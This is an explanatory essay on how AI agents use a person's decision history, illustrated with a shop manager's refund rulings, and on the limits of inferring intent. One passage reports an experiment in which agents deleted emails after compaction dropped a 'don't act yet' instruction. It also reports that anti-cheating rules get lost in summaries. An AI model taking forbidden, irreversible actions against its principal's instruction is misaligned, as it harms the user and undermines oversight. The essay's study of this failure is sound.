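# Whether an AI agent can act faithfully on a person's judgment from a record of past decisions

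## What it means to act on someone's judgment, and how agents store past decisions

An AI agent is a system, usually built around a language model, that acts for a person, called its principal. It can send a message, buy a ticket or approve a payment, whereas a chatbot only answers questions. Many agents now keep a decision history, a record of what the principal has chosen, approved and turned down, and use it to decide new cases when the principal is unavailable.

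Suppose the customer service manager at an online clothes shop ruled on refund claims herself for two years, and her agent now approves or refuses new claims in her name. The agent has a few thousand of her past rulings and the instructions she has typed over the months. Most claims are easy. If a shirt arrived in the wrong size and the customer sent it back within the week, anybody would approve the refund. Her record matters only for the other claims, where another manager might have ruled differently.

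### Four things "faithful" can mean

Suppose the manager once told the agent to refuse any claim made more than thirty days after delivery. She wanted to stop people from wearing a coat all winter and returning it in March. A polite customer then writes on day 34 that the zip on her coat broke the first time she wore it. The manager has ruled on many late claims before and, without noticing the pattern, has given refunds to customers who threatened a bad review and store credit to polite ones.

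An agent that makes the choice she would make offers store credit. An agent that obeys what she said refuses. An agent that serves her intent pays the refund, since a broken zip has nothing to do with wearing a coat all winter. An agent that matches what she would endorse on reflection also pays, but it has more to do, because she would probably be embarrassed to see her own pattern laid out and want to pay the earlier polite customers as well.

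Her intent and what she would decide on reflection can also differ on a single claim, because her aim might rest on a mistake. Suppose winter coat-wearers account for three claims in a thousand, and the limit drives away more business than it saves. An agent serving her aim would keep looking for worn coats, but she would drop the limit if she saw the figures.

These four meanings roughly follow a list in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020), which separates instructions, expressed intentions, revealed preferences (what a person's behaviour shows she prefers), informed preferences (what she would want if she were rational and informed), interests and values. The last two mostly don't apply here, because an agent that pursues whatever is objectively good for the manager, or morally right, is no longer acting on her judgment. Either might still limit what the agent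 should do for her.

Gabriel finds problems with each possible guide for an agent. Following instructions literally can produce results the person didn't want, as when King Midas's food turned to gold. Intentions can be misinformed or harmful. Behaviour is reliable evidence only about choices people actually face, which leaves out most emergencies, and people often choose things that hurt them. Informed preferences avoid some of these problems, but someone must first correct the observed preferences, and a shop's records don't show what its manager would have decided with perfect information.

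The gap between habit and aim turns up in very ordinary cases. Frazier and Joseph (2025), in *With AI Agents, 'Memory' Raises Policy and Privacy Questions*, imagine an agent that learns someone visits the pub after long days of meetings and starts reserving a table, while the person is trying to drink less. The prediction is fine and the booking is unwelcome. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) offers a sensible way to treat such a record: that paper argues that people construct their preferences out of values, norms and reasons, so preferences are informative about those things without being the target themselves. On that view the manager's rulings are evidence of what she cares about, and the agent can use them without copying the favouritism. (Even a correct ruling doesn't give the agent permission to issue it, which is a separate matter.)

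### How the history reaches the model

A language model keeps nothing between requests. It works from its context window, the limited amount of text it can take into account at once. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) says that memory turns this "stateless text generator" into an adaptive agent. To provide that memory in practice, either another program puts text about the manager back into the window, or someone changes the model itself.

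The crudest method is to paste the raw log of rulings into the model's prompt. This deletes nothing, but models get worse at using text as it gets longer, a problem engineers call context rot. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* traces this partly to the models' design, which relates every token (a word or piece of a word) to every other, so n tokens make n² pairs to track. *Slipstream* (2026) cites measured accuracy drops of 13.9% to 85%, even with all the relevant information present. A raw log can also lack information that affected a decision. If the manager refused a claim because the warehouse had just phoned her, the log shows the refusal but not the reason.

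Most systems therefore keep the rulings in a memory store outside the window and fetch a few when they seem relevant. The search often uses numerical representations of meaning. Rijo (2026) explains in *Agent memory* that these can match a query about "budget pacing" to a note about "daily spend limits". In the same way, a claim about a broken clasp could bring back rulings on broken zips. Storing rulings takes few resources, and *What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026) locates the bottleneck in retrieval. A ruling that the search misses has no effect on the decision. The search can also match claims on features that didn't matter to the manager. It may return ten rulings about coats when the useful precedent was about a pair of boots that the courier delivered late.

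Another option is to summarize the rulings in a profile, with lines such as "gives store credit on late claims". A profile fits easily in the context window, but it drops the exceptions, the reasons and the number of cases behind each line, and it can go out of date. ChatGPT has used several versions of this approach. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes how the saved memories of 2024 depended on strong cues, such as a request to remember something, and tended to go stale. A background process now rewrites the notes from past chats, so that "going to Singapore in July" becomes "went to Singapore" after the trip. On OpenAI's own tests, according to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*, adherence to users' preferences rose from 55.3% in 2025 to 71.3% in 2026. Users can read a summary of what the system remembers, but OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*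 warns that it may omit details, so the manager couldn't audit her agent by reading the summary alone.

Summarizing a person's record may do little harm when the goal is to predict their typical answers. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), a model predicted people's survey answers from two-hour interviews, and replacing the transcripts with bullet points lowered accuracy only from 69.4% to 68.7%. Summarizing does much more harm to instructions, and the clearest evidence comes from compaction.

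Compaction replaces a long conversation with a shorter summary. When the context window is nearly full, typically at 90 to 95%, the software around the model prompts it to summarize everything so far, discards the conversation and continues from the summary. Developers can keep recent turns word for word and write their own summarizing instructions, according to Anthropic's *Compaction overview*. A how-to guide from Anthropic covers compacting after a set number of tickets, which is close to how a refund agent would run. But whatever the summary leaves out no longer reaches the model in later steps of the session, as *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out.

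Compaction loses some kinds of instructions much more often than others. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) extracted 269 constraints that users had given in 44 real sessions between programmers and coding agents. Compaction lost 6.2% of the requirements about what to build, 35.9% of the instructions about how to work, and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. For the refund agent, "clear this week's claims" would probably survive, but "don't refund gift cards without asking me" might well be lost. Salle and colleagues suspect that a model writing a summary keeps what it needs to continue the task and drops prohibitions because the task can continue without them, even if it is then done incorrectly.

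The loss also compounds because each new summary draws on the last one. On a programming benchmark whose opening prompt contained three rules against cheating, the first summary omitted an average of 0.92 rules, and the tenth omitted 1.93. The rate varied widely by model, with Claude Opus 4.6 dropping 0.51 rules per compaction and GPT-5.3-Codex dropping 2.73. For the two models with the largest context windows in the comparison, task scores barely changed with the frequency of compaction, so a good score doesn't show that the rules are still in the summary.

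*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 17% of users' side constraints survived on average, compared with 81% of all constraints in the real coding sessions. Differences in set-up probably explain most of the gap. Wang and colleagues usually placed one instruction at the top of a very long conversation, often stitched together from unrelated ones, and mostly used smaller open-weight models to summarize it, so 17% is not a good estimate of the everyday rate.

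Their experiment on consequences is more informative. They asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until told. In 100 sessions, it deleted nothing before compaction, when its context was condensed into a summary. Afterwards, prompted only to carry on, it deleted emails in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had lost the instruction. Repeating the instruction after compaction cut the number of sessions with deletions to 13, so forgetting wasn't the whole problem. Wang and colleagues propose keeping constraints in a separate list and attaching it to every summary. This preserved over 90% of the constraints, and there seems to be little reason for a refund agent not to use such a list.

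The remaining method changes the model. *Learning to Remember* (2026), a survey, distinguishes memory held in outside text or databases from memory held in a model's weights or in adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that developers can train separately. A developer could train an adapter on the manager's rulings and then do without the log, but the adapter would have no entries to open, correct or delete. Training would blend a ruling made for an unusual reason into a general tendency, and if the manager changed her mind, the adapter would stay the same until someone retrained it.

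### Scoring the agent

The usual test uses held-out decisions, which are real rulings hidden from the agent. Testers might remove 500 old claims from the store, present them to the agent as new and count how often it rules as she did. This measures only the first meaning of "faithful". On the coat with the broken zip, an agent would score higher by copying her favouritism than by serving her purpose. Testers also need to remove near-duplicates of the held-out claims from the store, or the agent can look up the answers. Park and colleagues screened 54,694 pairings of survey and interview questions for this reason and removed 27 survey questions.

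Say the agent matches 68% of her held-out rulings. That number means little without a baseline, the score reachable without her personal record. If she approves 62% of claims, a program that approves everything matches her 62% of the time and knows nothing about her. It also helps to know how steady she is. Give her some old claims again a few weeks later, with the names changed, and suppose she repeats her own ruling 80% of the time. That is her test-retest consistency, and researchers generally treat it as the ceiling. There are then two ways to report the same result:

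- Relative to her own consistency: 68 ÷ 80 = 85%.
- Relative to the room above the baseline: (68 − 62) ÷ (80 − 62) = 6 ÷ 18, or about 33%.

The first kind of figure is common in work on digital twins, which are language models given personal data so that they answer as one particular person would. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026), for instance, describes a set of twins with 71.7% accuracy as reaching about 87.7% of the human benchmark. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) notes that an 85% of this sort is not a raw agreement rate. But the program that approves everything gets 62 ÷ 80, or 77.5%, on the same measure, so two years of rulings raised the score only from 77.5% to 85%. The 6 points out of 18 are a better measure of what the history is worth.

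Even those 6 points depend on choosing a fair baseline. The same model might match her 67% of the time if given the shop's written refund policy and none of her rulings, in which case her history would have added only one point.

An agent may also be able to match her more than 80% of the time, because her second ruling is as noisy as her first, whereas an agent that always gave her usual ruling would add no noise of its own. Suppose she is equally inconsistent on every claim and gives her usual ruling with probability p. Two of her rulings then agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², and setting this to 0.8 gives p ≈ 0.89. A perfect model of her usual ruling would match her 89% of the time, and the agent's 6 points would be 6 out of a possible 27. If she is instead certain about three claims in five and equally likely to rule either way on the rest, the limit is 80%. We can't distinguish these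 cases from a retest score alone, but asking her about the same claims several times would help.

Agreement is also weak evidence that an agent has learned what is particular to its principal. To measure that, researchers compute the correlation between agents' and principals' decisions across many people. Imagine four managers who would pay $10, $20, $30 and $40 on the same damaged coat, each with her own agent. If the agents pay $30, $40, $50 and $60, the correlation is perfect, but every payment is $20 too high. If all four agents pay $25, the average error falls to $10, but the agents have learned nothing about how the managers differ. Park and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained models to predict choices in games played for money. The trained models had smaller errors than the untrained ones but gave the same answer for nearly everyone.

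Noise also lowers correlations, so researchers sometimes divide the raw correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities (how consistently the person answers and how consistently the model does). On survey questions with ordered answers, this raised the best untrained simulation's correlation from 0.64 to 0.74. The corrected figure estimates how well the simulation tracks people's steadier opinions, but the ruling a customer gets still includes the noise. The size of the error matters most for the manager with one agent, while a chain needs the correlation to decide whether each manager needs her own agent or all of them could share one.

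## What a record of choices can reveal about intent

An agent could match every one of the manager's held-out rulings and still be wrong about what she wants. Suppose she approved every small claim from a loyal customer and refused every large claim from a new one, and her record contains no other kinds of claim. The rules "approve only small claims" and "approve only loyal customers' claims" both fit this record. If a loyal customer then asks for $400 back on a leather jacket, the first rule would refuse the claim and the second would approve it. Ten thousand more claims of the same two kinds wouldn't show which rule she follows, because they would all fit both. Held-out rulings don't help either, since they come from the same record.

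Robots that learn from demonstrations have the same problem. *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) gives the example of a robot that watches someone keep a coffee cup away from a laptop. The person meant to keep liquids away from anything that water would damage, but the robot may learn only to avoid laptops, and would then carry coffee over a phone.

### Inferring goals from behaviour

Researchers use inverse reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, to try to work out goals from behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which gives a number to each action in each situation, and the system learns to collect as much reward as it can. In the inverse problem, researchers start with the behaviour and look for the reward function that explains it.

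Copying a person's behaviour without inferring the reward behind it only works when the record contains similar cases. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that economists have long inferred preferences for this reason. Denmark's tax on new cars had hardly varied, for example, so past sales couldn't show directly what a lower tax would do. Researchers estimated what car buyers wanted and then computed how they would behave under other taxes. Similarly, if the clothes shop starts selling sofas, the manager's record will contain no decisions about sofas, but an agent that knew why she refuses late claims could still rule on a late claim for a sofa.

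Economists and computer scientists also both find that many reward functions fit the same behaviour. Some of this ambiguity is harmless, because doubling every reward or adding ten to all of them doesn't change the best choice. The ambiguity between small claims and loyal customers matters, but a few more varied claims would remove it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a worse kind, which arises because people make mistakes. This ambiguity can remain however many situations the agent observes.

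### The rational and the anti-rational manager

Armstrong and Mindermann treat a person's behaviour as the result of two hidden things, a reward function and a planner. The reward function R represents what the person wants. The planner p turns those wants into actions and includes all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. Applying the planner to the reward function gives the person's policy π, which is what they do in every situation: p(R) = π. The agent observes π and has to infer R from it.

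Suppose the manager refunds broken zips and refuses worn coats. At least three planner-reward pairs produce exactly these rulings:

| How she chooses | What she wants | What an agent serving that want would do |
|---|---|---|
| Rational: takes the option with the highest reward | +1 for refunding a broken zip or refusing a worn coat, −1 for the opposite | Rule as she does |
| Anti-rational: takes the option with the lowest reward | The same numbers with the signs reversed | Refund worn coats and refuse broken zips |
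| Indifferent: rules this way whatever the rewards are | 0 for everything | Anything at all |

Any record of rulings is compatible with any reward function, because there is always some planner, meaning a procedure that turns a reward function into decisions, that would produce those rulings from it. One such planner ignores the reward function and always gives the observed rulings.

Nobody believes in the anti-rational manager, but we can't rule her out by preferring simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a thing. Applying the planner to the reward must yield her rulings, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than the rulings themselves. The silly pairs take only a line or two more than the rulings, which makes them about as simple as an explanation can get. One of them is "give 1 to whatever she does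 and 0 to everything else, then take the highest". Negating both halves of the true pair also gives a pair that is almost exactly as simple, with the opposite goal.

The true pair is probably longer than the silly ones, because it has to specify where she goes wrong and by how much. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this step but don't prove it. The other steps also depend on using a "reasonable" programming language, since someone could design one in which the true pair is one character long. Even with these gaps, I don't think simplicity can identify the true pair, because the pair with two minus signs is barely longer in any language that can express a minus sign.

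The proof assumes that the agent knows what the manager would do in every situation, so it does not limit an agent that only has to predict her decisions. But an agent that has to serve her intent could predict every decision and still not know what that intent is.

Partial anti-rationality is common, though total anti-rationality is a curiosity. The manager's favouritism towards customers who threaten a bad review may be an example. She may favour them on purpose because she cares about reviews, or she may want to treat everyone alike but give in under pressure. Her rulings are identical in both cases, but the agent should carry on as she does in the first and pay the polite customers too in the second.

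### Assumptions, background knowledge and reasons

People often agree when they judge someone's motives. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we must share assumptions about what people want and how they go wrong, and that we didn't get these assumptions from watching behaviour alone. An agent also needs some such assumptions to infer a person's intent from a record of their choices.

The usual assumption is that people choose better options more often than worse ones. In the standard formula, the probability of an option is proportional to e^(βr), where r is its reward and β measures how reliably the person picks the best option. With β = 1, if the manager values a refund at one unit more than store credit, she gives the refund about 73% of the time. This rules out the anti-rational manager, but it treats every mistake as random. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human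 Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. If we treat her mistake as random, we can't tell whether she underestimated the work or wanted to finish even later.

If we know about a bias, we can put it in the model. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) did this for false beliefs and temptation in a simple grid world, and its algorithm made the same kinds of inferences as human judges. But modeling the wrong bias can cause harm. An agent that attributed the student's late nights to a weakness for short-term pleasures might conclude that she enjoys those nights, and delete her draft so that she can write it again.

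Shah and colleagues therefore tried to learn the biases from data on simulated people who were, for example, overconfident or short-sighted. They still had to assume that a person makes the same kinds of mistakes across similar tasks, and either that she is close to rational or that her goals are known in some tasks. Learning the biases worked better than assuming the wrong ones. But they used a neural network to model the person's planning, and its errors outweighed the benefit of learning the biases. Networks have improved a great deal since 2019, so that result may no longer hold, but the extra assumptions would be needed even with a better network.

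Mistakes can also be informative. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example in which a rational person walks away from a dangerous hole whatever she wants, while an over-optimistic person risks it to reach the prize she values more, so only the optimist's choice reveals her taste. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study people who are still finding out what they like. They prove that if we know only that a person's choices approach the best one over time, we can learn which option is best by predicting whatever she did last, but no method is guaranteed to recover the rest of her reward function. If she keeps making mistakes that follow the e^(βr) formula, their frequencies reveal how much she values each option. An agent can learn from a manager who always settles on store credit that she likes it best, but not how much she would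 mind a refund instead, which matters when the store credit system is down.

A language model brings much richer assumptions, because it was trained on a huge amount of what people write about each other's motives. The impossibility result concerns inference from behaviour alone, so it doesn't rule out learning the shared assumptions from text. Amin and colleagues give a language model descriptions of movements a person prefers and doesn't prefer in the same scene, and prompt it to infer the intent that explains the difference. On four tabletop tasks with more than 50 unfamiliar objects, the inferred intent helped a robot predict which of two movements the person would prefer. Their method beat the next best by 7% on the two simpler tasks and 20% on the two harder ones. The other methods tended to match objects by look or name, so they confused a toothbrush with a paintbrush.

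General knowledge can also account for much of a prediction's accuracy. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) asked 267 people to choose between pairs of lotteries and had Claude Opus 4.5 predict their later choices. The model was right 65% of the time with no information about the person, and 74% of the time when given 13 of the person's past choices. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time, so general knowledge and the problems themselves contributed 15 percentage points and the personal record added 9.

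General knowledge is least useful where a person is unusual, and that is where an agent most needs her record. *PersonaMem-v2* (2025) tested whether models could infer preferences that users had only implied in past conversations. Accuracy was 48.9% when the preference fitted a stereotype, 41.6% when it was neutral and 33.0% when it went against the stereotype. It fell to 17.5% when the models had to distinguish the user's own preferences from someone else's. A refund agent could easily make the same mistake by treating a ruling that the manager had only passed on from her boss as her own judgment.

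Recorded reasons are more direct evidence of intent. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, but Bob is playing as if his is stronger, and she calls. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he will. She would make the same call whether she was trying to win or to lose. A record of her reasoning would show which she intended, provided that the words in it mean what they seem to mean.

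A short note could serve the same purpose for the refund agent. "Approved, she's been with us since 2019" and "approved, not worth arguing over $20" point to different rules, and either note would be better evidence of how to handle the leather jacket than another ten thousand claims like those already in the record.

One reason for caution is that people's accounts of their own values shift with things as trivial as the order of the questions, as Armstrong and Mindermann note. Another is that people are not very good at writing their preferences down. Ellis and Huang had participants write instructions for the model with their own 13 past choices in front of them. The model was 71% accurate with these instructions, slightly worse than with the choices themselves, and just two past choices on hard problems worked as well as the instructions. When Claude wrote the description from the same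 choices, accuracy was 73%, so better instructions were possible, though Claude's were more than six times as long. However, the participants had to sum up their whole attitude to risk, which is harder than writing a note about one refund.

Choices and words probably work best together. *Masked IRL* (2025) builds on the observation that an ambiguous command can become clear when paired with a demonstration. When the two conflict, the result may depend on the model. Given a person's choices and instructions that pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 did so 49% of the time. A shop that switches AI suppliers could therefore change how it treats customers whose instructions conflict with their past choices.

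### Assistance games

So far the manager has acted without regard to the agent, and the agent has only watched. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models both as players in one game, now usually called an assistance game. A person and an agent act in the same world and receive the same reward, which depends on a parameter θ that only the person knows. The agent aims to get her what she wants, but it is uncertain what that is. It doesn't adopt her desires as its own, so if she wants coffee, it should try to get her coffee rather than want coffee itself.

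This gives the person a reason to teach. In one example, a woman values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ. She makes two items while the robot watches, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If θ is 0.49 and she considers only her own two items, she makes two staples, worth 1.02. The robot then concludes that she prefers staples and makes 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she instead makes one of each, her items are worth 1.00, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.02 on her own items and gains 4.1 on the robot's. When both play optimally, she makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, roughly 0.45 to 0.55.

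The same choice therefore means different things depending on why the person made it. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) argues formally that what the agent should conclude from an action depends on the person's whole way of choosing. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found that in the solutions to larger games, the person teaches, the robot interprets her actions as teaching, and she ends up better off. But most of the manager's record dates from before she had an agent. She was clearing a queue, and an agent that looked for lessons in those rulings would find some she never intended. Labeling the rulings she intends as examples would help.

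The agent can also gain by asking. Suppose the right ruling on the leather jacket is worth 10 to the manager, the wrong one is worth 0, and interrupting her subtracts 1. If the agent finds the two rules equally likely, ruling now is worth 5 on average, while asking is worth 10 − 1 = 9. If it is 95% sure of one rule, ruling now is worth 9.5, so it should rule without asking. Asking is also pointless if every possible answer would lead to the same ruling, however uncertain the agent is.

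*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) builds this calculation into language-model agents. Each agent proposes several possible intents, judges how well each fits the conversation, simulates the answers to a question, and asks it only if the expected improvement outweighs the burden of asking. On household planning tasks with simulated users, this method satisfied 56 to 59% of preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained specifically to ask for clarification, and used roughly a fifth as many questions.

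Assistance games used to be toy problems with around ten possible goals, but *AssistanceZero* (2025) works with about 10^400. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient methods for a person and an assistant to learn near-optimal behaviour over repeated rounds. But *When to Ask a Question* (2026) observes that a sensible user stops explaining once the next detail would take more time than it is worth, so she can benefit from the system and still not get quite what she wanted.

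A deeper objection is that θ may not exist. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that being unsure which utility function a person has is different from being unsure whether she has one, and that if some values can't be measured against each other, there is no true function to find. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, constructing a preference includes working out how far one's values can be traded off at all. Experiments support the view that people partly construct their preferences at the moment of choice. In one study that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods. In the lottery experiment, three quarters of the participants showed at least one reversal that standard utility theory forbids, and those with more reversals were harder to predict from either their choices or their instructions.

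The objection seems right about some claims and not others. The manager knew she wanted to stop people returning worn coats long before the agent asked. She may have had no view at all on loyal customers with expensive jackets. If the agent asks her, it doesn't uncover a hidden preference so much as prompt her to form one, and the wording of the question may tip the answer. Asking is still worthwhile, because the decision is hers to make, but the agent should store the answer together with the question and not treat it as proof of what she always wanted. (If she answers differently next week, which answer should count is a question about whose wishes the agent serves, and belongs with the philosophical arguments.)

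### What the record needs

The easiest way to improve the record is to add more varied cases. A decision on one large claim from a loyal customer, or on one small claim from a new customer, would show whether the person was deciding by loyalty or by claim size. Thousands of claims could not show this, because loyal customers had made only small claims and new customers only large ones.

Borderline cases are especially informative. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) studies yes-or-no decisions made under uncertainty. Suppose the manager refuses a claim when the probability that the customer wore the coat all winter exceeds some threshold c. If every coat in the record is either obviously worn or obviously faulty, c could be anything between 0 and 1. If she pays at 30% and refuses at 40%, c is about 0.35, so she considers a wrongly paid refund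 nearly twice as bad as a wrongly refused one (0.65 against 0.35). The number of rulings needed to estimate c grows in proportion to 1/(p·ε), where ε is the error we will accept and p is how densely the cases fall near the threshold. Halving the error therefore takes twice as many rulings, and no number of rulings is enough if the record has no doubtful cases. Ellis and Huang's results are consistent with this. Two choices on easy problems raised accuracy only from 65% to 68%, while two on hard problems raised it to the level of a written instruction.

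The record should also include the options she turned down and the ones she never had. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026) warns that someone who seems to prefer staying home may have children to look after or no usable transport. If the shop introduced store credit only last June, her earlier refusals don't show that she prefers refusing to giving store credit. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) examines what happens when a robot is wrong about which options a person had. Some of these mistakes are harmless on average, but *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) describes the same line of work as showing that others can be catastrophic. A list of the buttons on her screen at the time would take almost no space to store.

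The manager's reasons matter most when she departs from her usual practice. An unexplained exception could be a mistake, a favour or the limit of a rule. A reason can also tell the agent how general the rule is. Amin and colleagues found that language models judge this unpredictably. If the manager refuses the loyal customer's $400 claim and writes "over $300 I want to see photos first", the agent learns a rule that was in neither of its two hypotheses.

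## How small errors of imitation grow over a sequence of decisions

Most refund claims are unrelated. If the agent gets 1% of them wrong, it makes about one mistake per hundred claims, and a mistake on one claim doesn't affect the others. Mistakes can multiply when one decision affects the next, as in a long dispute. Suppose a customer's suit arrives with a torn sleeve. The manager usually settles such disputes over a dozen emails, and she never promises money before seeing photos. If the agent mistakenly does so once, the customer will quote the promise in his next email. The manager's record contains no email like that, so the agent has no example of how she would reply.

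### Behaviour cloning and the compounding bound

The simplest way to imitate someone is behaviour cloning. A developer treats each recorded decision as a separate example and trains a model to predict the person's decision from the situation. An agent that looks up similar past decisions and follows them does much the same thing without the training. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, point out that predicting the next word of a text is a special case of behaviour cloning, so language models are first trained this way too.

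Most learning theory assumes that a model will face the same mix of cases it trained on. A clone breaks this assumption, because its own decisions help to produce its later cases. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the resulting cost can grow with the square of the number of decisions. Say a dispute takes T decisions, each decision can cost at most 1, and the agent's average error rate is ε in the situations the manager herself reached. The argument then has three steps:

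1. Until its first mistake, the agent is in situations she would have reached, so its measured error rates apply. The chance that it has made a mistake by any given point is at most the sum of those rates, which is Tε.
2. After a mistake it may be somewhere she never was, and in the worst case it gets everything wrong from then on. The expected extra cost of each decision is therefore at most Tε.
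3. There are T decisions, so the total extra cost is at most T × Tε = T²ε.

With an error rate of 1% and 50 decisions, the bound is 25. Without compounding, the expected number of mistakes would be 0.5.

It takes an odd case to reach 25. The 1% is an average, so it could all come from the opening email, which the agent gets wrong half the time. If a bad opening ruins everything after it, the expected cost is 0.5 × 50 = 25. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, also cite a milder example, in which each answer builds on the previous one. An error there makes every later answer wrong until a second error happens to reverse it. At an error rate of 1%, the expected numbers of mistakes are:

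| Decisions in sequence | No compounding | Each answer builds on the last | Worst-case bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 9.4 | 25 |
| 100 | 1 | 28.7 | 100 |

Errors can grow even faster for robots. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that errors can grow exponentially when actions vary smoothly, like the angle of a steering wheel, but at most polynomially when actions are chosen from a fixed list. The paper also shows that cloning avoids exponential growth if the recorded behaviour is spread widely enough, which is another reason to want varied cases in the manager's record.

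### Correcting the cases the copy reaches

Ross and Bagnell's follow-up paper introduced a remedy called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. A developer trains a first copy on the person's record and lets it run. The person then reviews the situations the copy got into and marks what she would have done in each. The developer adds these answers to the record, trains a new copy on everything, and repeats the process. In the suit dispute, the developer would show the manager the email that quotes the mistaken promise, and she would write the reply she'd send.

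Ross and colleagues tested this on a racing game where a badly steered kart falls off a track floating in space. Copies trained only on a human player's laps didn't improve with more laps, because the laps were all very similar and contained no recoveries from mistakes. After 15 rounds of training with DAgger, the kart never fell off. In a Mario game, the copy often got stuck against obstacles, because the expert it imitated, a planning program, always jumped from further back and so gave no examples of getting unstuck.

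DAgger also adds data, which could have explained the gain by itself, but for at least one robot the source of the labels mattered more than their number. *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter* (2026) reports results for a robot that retrieves objects from a pile. With 26,373 labels in each case, the robot succeeded 66.7% of the time when the labels came from the teacher's own runs and 87.8% when they came from situations the learner had reached. Even with 111,555 labels from the teacher's runs, it succeeded only 78.8% of the time.

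DAgger's guarantee replaces T²ε with roughly uTε. Here ε is the error rate in the situations the agent itself reaches, and u is the most harm one mistake can add if the person takes over straight afterwards. If the manager can fix the mistaken promise with an apology, u is small. If the promise binds the shop, u might be so large that the correction doesn't help. The guarantee also assumes that some learnable policy fits her answers across all the situations the agent reaches, and that training runs for enough rounds. *Physical AI* (2026) stresses that the guarantee gives no assurance for any particular finite amount of data, and that corrections help only if they are accurate and cover the failures that matter.

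The main drawback is how much of the person's time this takes. The race track experiment used about 1,000 steering labels per round, or about 15,000 over 15 rounds. If the manager spent a minute on each of 15,000 emails, she would need 250 hours. A language model would probably need far fewer corrections, but each one uses some of the time she hoped to save by delegating. In some variants the agent asks for help when it is unsure, which works only as well as it can estimate its own uncertainty. In others the person takes over when she sees the agent going wrong, so she has to be watching.

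Language-model agents have an extra difficulty, because they reread their own earlier messages before each step. The unfamiliar situation therefore includes everything the agent has already written. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025) deals with this by letting the agent start a programming task and having an expert model finish it. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) likewise uses a model as the teacher, which saves human labour. But a stronger model doesn't know how this particular manager would answer the customer, so she would still have to provide at least some of the corrections. (Whether people should train personal models under constant correction is one of the arguments about copying a person at all.)

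### When plain cloning is enough

Cloning can do better on long tasks than the quadratic bound suggests. Rohatgi and colleagues restate a result that two of them proved with another researcher in 2024. It assumes that the agent trains with the logarithmic loss, which penalizes it heavily for giving a low probability to something the person actually did, and that her way of deciding is among the policies the agent could learn. If she also always decides the same way in the same situation, the expected shortfall is roughly R × log B / n, where n is the number of complete disputes in the record, B is the number of candidate policies, and R is the most that can be lost in one whole dispute. The formula doesn't include the number of decisions in a dispute, so with 1,000 candidate policies and 700 recorded disputes, the shortfall is about 1% of R, leaving out constant factors, whether a dispute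 takes five emails or fifty.

This is consistent with the older bound, which assumes the error rate stays fixed as sequences get longer. Seven hundred disputes of fifty emails contain ten times as many decisions as seven hundred disputes of five, so an agent that learns from the longer disputes should make fewer errors per email. An agent that has seen 700 opening emails would also be unlikely to get the opening email wrong half the time. If every email can add 1 to the loss, then R equals T and the shortfall grows only in proportion to length.

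The manager's record probably doesn't meet these conditions. When she refused a claim because the warehouse had phoned, the log left out the call, so no policy based on the log can match hers. Rohatgi and colleagues show that cloning errors can then grow with the length of the sequence again, even when a good approximation to her policy is available. The problem also affects DAgger-style methods that train on one decision at a time. Better statistical methods exist in principle, but they take too much computation, and logging the phone calls would be much easier.

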